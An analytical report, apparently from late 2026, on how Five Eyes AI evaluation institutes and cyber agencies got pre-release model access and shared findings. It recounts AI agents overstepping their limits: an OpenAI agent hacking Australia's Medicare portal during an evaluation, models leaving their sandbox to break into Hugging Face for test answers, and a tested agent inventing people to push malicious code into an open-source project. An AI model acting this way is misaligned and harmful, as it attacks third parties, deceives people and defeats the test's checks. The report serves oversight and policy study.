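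Anthropic hasn't publicly explained why it left out the British. The US government is the most likely reason, since the company linked wider access to talks with Washington in its announcement. Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions while UK AISI was testing it, and Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, according to Ticong. The company might therefore have hesitated to give the same testers a newer version, but that wouldn't explain why it excluded every other organisation outside the United States.

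OpenAI treated UK AISI differently at almost the same time. The Cabinet Office told ITPro in the week of 7 September that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release "only last week". The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September, confirms the pre-release testing. OpenAI also let the testers switch off the model's cyber classifiers. If the White House was already restricting British access at the start of September, it either hadn't asked OpenAI to withhold the model or had cleared it in time.

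On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Business Standard reports that a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Publicly, the British government said only that UK AISI was still working closely with the Americans and the companies.

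Nobody has established which models the request affected. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* connects it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies released on 22 September. If ITPro is right, UK AISI missed three more pre-release tests, although it could have tested the public versions by the time the story appeared. No official has confirmed on the record that UK AISI was refused early access to any of the three models.

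The senior American official told Politico that going first had been US policy "with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with British testing of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless the policy concerned only the order of testing. It seems plausible that OpenAI showed GPT-6 Astra to the Americans and then to the British before launching it, but there isn't enough public detail to confirm this.

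### What changed in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its request. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed in a speech the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributed this to work with developers and the US government.

The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as saying he had worked with the Americans and the companies "to retain access", wording that implies Britain had never lost it. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. British officials have confirmed on the record that UK AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release and that it was testing the latest models by 12 October. Evidence for the White House request and its withdrawal comes mainly from press reports and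 unnamed officials, though the reports are consistent with one another.

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that Google had planned to restrict it to vetted cyber security experts, so getting access was an achievement for UK AISI. But Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and access to a Google model does not show that either company had resumed giving its models to British testers.

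The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's, but British testers had missed Mythos 5.1 before either appeared. The gap is 40 days if counted from that model's release on 1 September. That figure is rough because UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra during that period and the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it. It is also unclear whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

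Better evidence came in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. UK AISI was among three outside organisations that had tested their shared underlying model beforehand, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber, reports that OpenAI also gave the institute an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies named by Politico have therefore resumed giving British testers important models before release.

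| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Yes | British minister in the House of Lords |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Letter from UK AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes | UK AISI's own report |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports only |
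| Gemini 4 Argon | Autumn | Unclear; tests under way on 12 October | British AI minister |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | By 10 November | Yes | Help Net Security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes | OpenAI, as TRT Haber reports |

The GPT-6.2 Astra test was useful to the government almost immediately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists had reviewed the network's security design and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. That makes Zero Energy more realistic than a network built around a few planted weaknesses. AISI had expected to use it for several months, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50.

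UK AISI gave the prime minister the results before it published them on 1 December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences urgently and to disconnect any system that doesn't need the internet. UK AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to repeat the attack. Even so, the institute probably could not have published such a finding two weeks after launch if it had started work on launch day.

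### Did the alliance fail, or did it restore access?

A sceptic would say the alliance failed when it mattered. Britain had worked with the American institute for more than two years and had supplied some of the methods and attacks for their joint tests. Washington still included Britain in a ban on all foreigners in June, and Anthropic excluded it along with everyone else in September. Andy Burnham met Trump in New York two days before Politico's report, but if the White House had already made its request, the meeting evidently didn't get it reversed immediately.

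Judging by the published summary, none of this broke the 2024 memorandum, because the two governments never promised each other access to unreleased models. It is too strong to say that the agreement failed, but sceptics are right that it gave Britain no visible protection. Public accounts of October don't credit US CAISI or the memorandum with restoring Britain's access to the models, although American testers may have argued for their British colleagues in private.

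British ministers would say the relationship restored access. Narayan credited both the King's summit at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the United Nations in New York. NDTV Profit describes the outcome as the reversal of a US policy that had required prior White House approval. That account is more consistent with successful lobbying than with the routine end of a security review.

This evidence is not conclusive. The White House had asked for British testing to wait, and it may have finished its own reviews by October. The main account of the lobbying comes from the minister who did it, and he had good reason to present the result as his success. Neither government has published the dates when the Americans finished with each model and the British received it, which would make the evidence easier to judge.

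The European Union offers a rough comparison. The Next Web reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 before its release three months earlier. The alliance is only one possible reason for Britain's earlier access. UK AISI has more experience than ENISA of testing frontier models, and developers might be warier of an EU agency because the EU also regulates them.

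Britain's political relationship with Washington probably helped to restore access, while the technical agreement between the institutes had little visible effect. Cooperation may have helped indirectly by making UK AISI better at testing and therefore more valuable to the companies. But UK AISI would have been large and skilled without it, and its size and skill may have mattered more.

Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Americans don't appear to have published any guarantee to Britain, so another request from the White House could interrupt testing again.

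Canada and Australia have even less to rely on. The October accounts concern only Britain, and it is unclear whether Canada or Australia asked for similar access. If Washington agreed because Britain belongs to the alliance, they should have a good chance of getting the same terms. If it agreed because of UK AISI's expertise or ties with the companies, their much smaller institutes will find it harder.

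## What allies tell each other about incidents and risks

An institute's early access to a model helps its allies only if the institute can share what it finds. How freely it can share depends on the kind of information.

| Information | Usual channel | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | An institute's or agency's website | Delay, and whatever the publisher leaves out |
| Unpublished test results | Direct contact between institutes | The published agreements encourage sharing but set no deadline or minimum |
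| Material covered by a developer's contract | The developer, or an institute with the developer's consent | Confidentiality terms, or a government request such as the White House's in September 2026 |
| Classified intelligence | Intelligence and cyber agencies | Clearances and secrecy rules; the memorandum between Australia and Canada leaves this material out |

Some findings fall into more than one row, such as any from a classified US CAISI test of an unreleased model. The agreements between institutes are most useful for results that neither a contract nor a secrecy law covers, and outsiders can't tell how many of those there are.

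Australia got a lot out of publicly available findings in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and two days later the Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), issued a notice that pointed to the company's blog post. UK AISI published its test results six days after the announcement. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing.

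On 30 April, ASD drew directly on the British results in an update telling Australian organisations that Mythos was the first model to link separate attack steps into a complete intrusion by itself. ASD also passed on caveats, including that the test had no active defenders and that the model often failed in segmented networks. UK AISI had found that the model kept improving as testers gave it more computing power, so ASD warned that attackers' abilities would increasingly depend on how much computing power and time they had.

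In this case, one country's testing clearly improved another's advice before the two governments had signed their memorandum. A private briefing could have reached ASD sooner, but ASD updated its advice 17 days after the British published, so waiting for publication probably wasn't the main cause of the delay.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach

Incidents that only a company knows about are a harder test of information sharing between allies. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation, without the safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government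 gave to parliament.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the effect on privacy minor.

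| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Who had learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | No sign that anyone had noticed |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | Still only OpenAI, because nobody opens the email |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, finds the email after almost 36 hours | Services Australia |
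| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and reports it | ASD |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the rest of government | The prime minister's office, the cyber coordinator and the Australian institute |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | The public |

The Australian institute learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. For the first 54 of those days, there is no sign that anyone knew. OpenAI then took about 29 days to tell Australia, and the Australian government took another nine to tell the institute.

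OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its agents' past runs, after some of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It attributed the delay in telling Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in California in early September. The company had already documented the breach, but it is unclear whether Altman knew about it. OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

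The timeline in Information Age names no American or British body that knew about the breach before Australia did, and Albanese directed his complaints at OpenAI. The company works with both US CAISI and UK AISI on testing, so either could have heard about the breach in August, but there is no evidence that either did. Without evidence that an ally had information to share, it would be wrong to count this as a failure of the alliance.

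Cooperation between institutes still didn't solve this problem. Their agreements cover research and testing, and did not require OpenAI to tell anyone anything. Even if OpenAI had told UK AISI in August, a confidentiality agreement might have stopped the institute from warning the Australian government without the company's permission.

Allies could do more to compare incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Each government probably hears mainly about victims in its own country, and one breached statistics portal looks like an isolated case. If the five governments pooled the notices they received, they might see which kinds of system the agents tend to attack and what the attacks look like in server logs. That could help with another failure.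 According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese asked investigators to examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach themselves.

### What Australia changed

Australia's first fixes were domestic. Katy Gallagher, the government services minister, asked officials to move the old portal's data to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. She also admitted that staff checked the tip-off inbox only once a day, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports. Daily checks are slow by current standards. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers usually exploit a vulnerability about ten hours after someone detects it.

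A taskforce that included ASD and the Australian institute then carried out a rapid review. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but didn't release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that Australia will require AI companies to report hacks, but the recommendation only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. It sets no rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes.

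Officials will also explore legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, and a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government promised a new regulator that could penalise companies and evaluate their models, and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It is unclear how the regulator and the Australian institute would divide testing.

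Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, in a letter to Albanese on 12 October. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would give Australia access that doesn't depend on Britain, but only if companies want to train models there.

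Under its planned national standards, the Australian government wants companies to report rogue-agent incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) as well as to the affected organisation, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). This may be the most relevant change for allies, because ASD already works with the other Five Eyes cyber agencies and could warn them quickly. The promised legal protections could hinder this, because companies will probably want limits on how officials use their reports, and those limits might prevent ASD from sharing them abroad.

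Britain is considering its own reporting rules in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ASPI reports that President Trump rejected new US federal rules in favour of a voluntary accord with AI companies. An Australian law should therefore produce reports about Australian victims, but Australia would still depend on the companies or its allies to learn from incidents elsewhere.

### UK AISI's own incident

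In July 2026 the information about an incident belonged to one of the institutes, UK AISI. It was testing seven models on two simulated networks, one new and one older, to compare the networks. It had given the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the test, in ten of the 122 runs.

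Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

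In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI has found no real-world harm.

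Several mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and no system monitored the runs live. UK AISI has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and testers must now justify internet access instead of getting it by default. It is also checking that tasks are solvable as intended and searching old tests for similar behaviour.

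A partner institute could have used this information immediately. UK AISI describes its settings as common practice in frontier evaluations, so the American, Canadian or Australian institutes may well have had tests with the same weakness. If a warning from UK AISI had led one of them to cut off internet access, cooperation would have prevented a specific mistake.

There is no public evidence that this happened. UK AISI reports that it contacted GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and other affected parties. It was also investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned an independent review by METR. It doesn't mention telling another government's institute, and none of the other three institutes appears to have announced a change to its tests in response. It still seems quite likely that UK AISI warned the US government privately, because it had published a joint assessment of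 Kimi K3 with US CAISI only five days before the discovery.

But a warning doesn't always prevent a mistake. On 24 July ASD described how OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test with their safeguards off. The models had left their test environment, reached the internet and broken into the platform to get the answers to the test. The unsanctioned behaviour in the British test began the day after ASD's warning.

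UK AISI admits that it didn't reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough, though it had very little time. The two tests also differed, because OpenAI's models found their own way to the internet, while UK AISI had deliberately given its agents access. But testers who read about another organisation's accident can easily conclude that their own set-up is different. A partner who knows both set-ups might spot what they have in common, which is a good reason for institutes to talk regularly about how they run tests as well as what they find.

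The closest thing to an American response came in October, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling rogue agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The guide is mainly for organisations that train highly capable agents or evaluate them on long tasks with little human supervision, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. The British case may have influenced the guide, since UK AISI's July test fits that description well and US CAISI is part of NIST. But so many agents misbehaved in 2026 that the guide would probably have appeared anyway.

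### The cyber agencies' channel

The Five Eyes cyber agencies have two advantages over the institutes. They belong to, or work closely with, intelligence services whose staff hold clearances. All five countries also take part, including New Zealand, which has no evaluation institute. The agencies describe their partnership as "deep and transparent".

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies published two joint documents on frontier AI in the first half of 2026. *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, covers the safe use of AI agents. On 22 June the heads of the agencies issued *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement to business leaders. They warned that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence within months, and urged organisations to patch faster, limit access and replace unsupported systems.

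The June statement cites no test results from any institute. Citations would be unusual in a three-page statement to company boards, and the agencies may have relied on unpublished or classified tests. The evidence behind the May guidance is harder to identify. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* lists only cyber agencies as publishers, so the institutes had no formal part in releasing it.

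The link between testing and cyber advice is easier to see within individual countries. ASD used the British Mythos results in April, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acted on UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in December. UK AISI also referred readers of its incident report to the agencies' call for action. This suggests the testers and cyber agencies read each other's published work, but it is little evidence of what they share in private.

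The United States also issues some AI warnings without its allies. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory, listed in NSA's *News & Highlights*, on Chinese companies that copy the abilities of American models. The October guide to rogue agents was also an American publication. The allies could read both but had no say in the advice.

Governments can issue sound general advice without knowing about a specific incident. Australia's home affairs department warned 104 government bodies on 27 May that AI was shortening the time available to fix vulnerabilities, ASPI reports. On 22 June, the Five Eyes agencies called old, unsupported systems "easy targets", but nobody in the Australian government knew that OpenAI's agent had broken into the ageing Medicare portal three days earlier. By October, ASD's annual threat report listed the unintended actions of AI agents and model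 testing among the new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*.

The cyber agencies look like the better channel for urgent warnings about a breach. ASD heard about the Medicare portal about four days before the Australian institute did, and ASD's job is to help the victim. The institutes are better placed to share lessons about running tests, because an agency that advises hospitals and banks has little reason to circulate the details of a faulty prompt.

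UK AISI's July incident belonged in both channels because it was both an attack on real organisations and a mistake in test design. The institutes could cover such cases with little effort by agreeing to tell each other within a day whenever they stop a test for safety reasons. A short message about the settings involved would often be enough, and it wouldn't need to name the model or reveal anything a developer considers confidential. None of the published agreements appears to include such a commitment.
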